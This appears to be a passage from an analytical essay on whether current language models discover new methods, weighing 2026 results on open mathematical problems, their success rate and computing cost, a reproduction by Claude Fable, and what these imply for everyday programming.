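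Even without the Navier–Stokes result, the other cases show that the best current models can find methods that nobody gave them. The general claim that language models only fill in templates from their training data is no longer tenable. Contest results obtained without hints had already suggested this, but they were weaker evidence because the problem setters knew a solution and similar problems had appeared before.

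It is much harder to say how often models do this in everyday programming. The October success rate of about 9% comes from problems that specialists had failed to solve, so it is a bad estimate for a task like counting pairs. Ordinary requests are usually easier, but they are less complete than a mathematical conjecture, which states exactly what a proof must establish.

Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, suggests that the October results might reflect clever use of computer-generated training data and automatic proof checking, and might not generalize to fields where these methods are unavailable. OpenAI has disclosed too little about its procedure to rule this out. The objection is weaker for programming than for, say, medicine, because good tests can check programs too.

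The cost per success is also uncertain. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. If the failed problems cost as much as the successful ones, including them raises the cost per result about 11 times, to between $1,100 and $11,000. Willison (2026) noticed the same gap in OpenAI's earlier release, which reported a cost of under $2,000 for each of the ten solutions but not how many problems cost as much and stayed unsolved. A mathematician may find that cheap for a famous conjecture, but a programmer who wants a faster loop would do better to name a method in the prompt, such as using a hash table.

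Publicly available models can have these abilities too. After OpenAI published its ten results, Alpöge said that Claude Fable, which was publicly available, had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours from a generic prompt and without internet access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. This is good evidence that a second company's model could find some of the methods. It isn't a success rate for open problems in general, because these ten were already known to be within reach of a similar system. It also doesn't cover the smaller, cheaper models that many people use for code. Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't solve most of the Brainfuck problems even when given the right approach and helper code, and the 2026 proofs give no reason to think it would do better if it had to find the approach as well.
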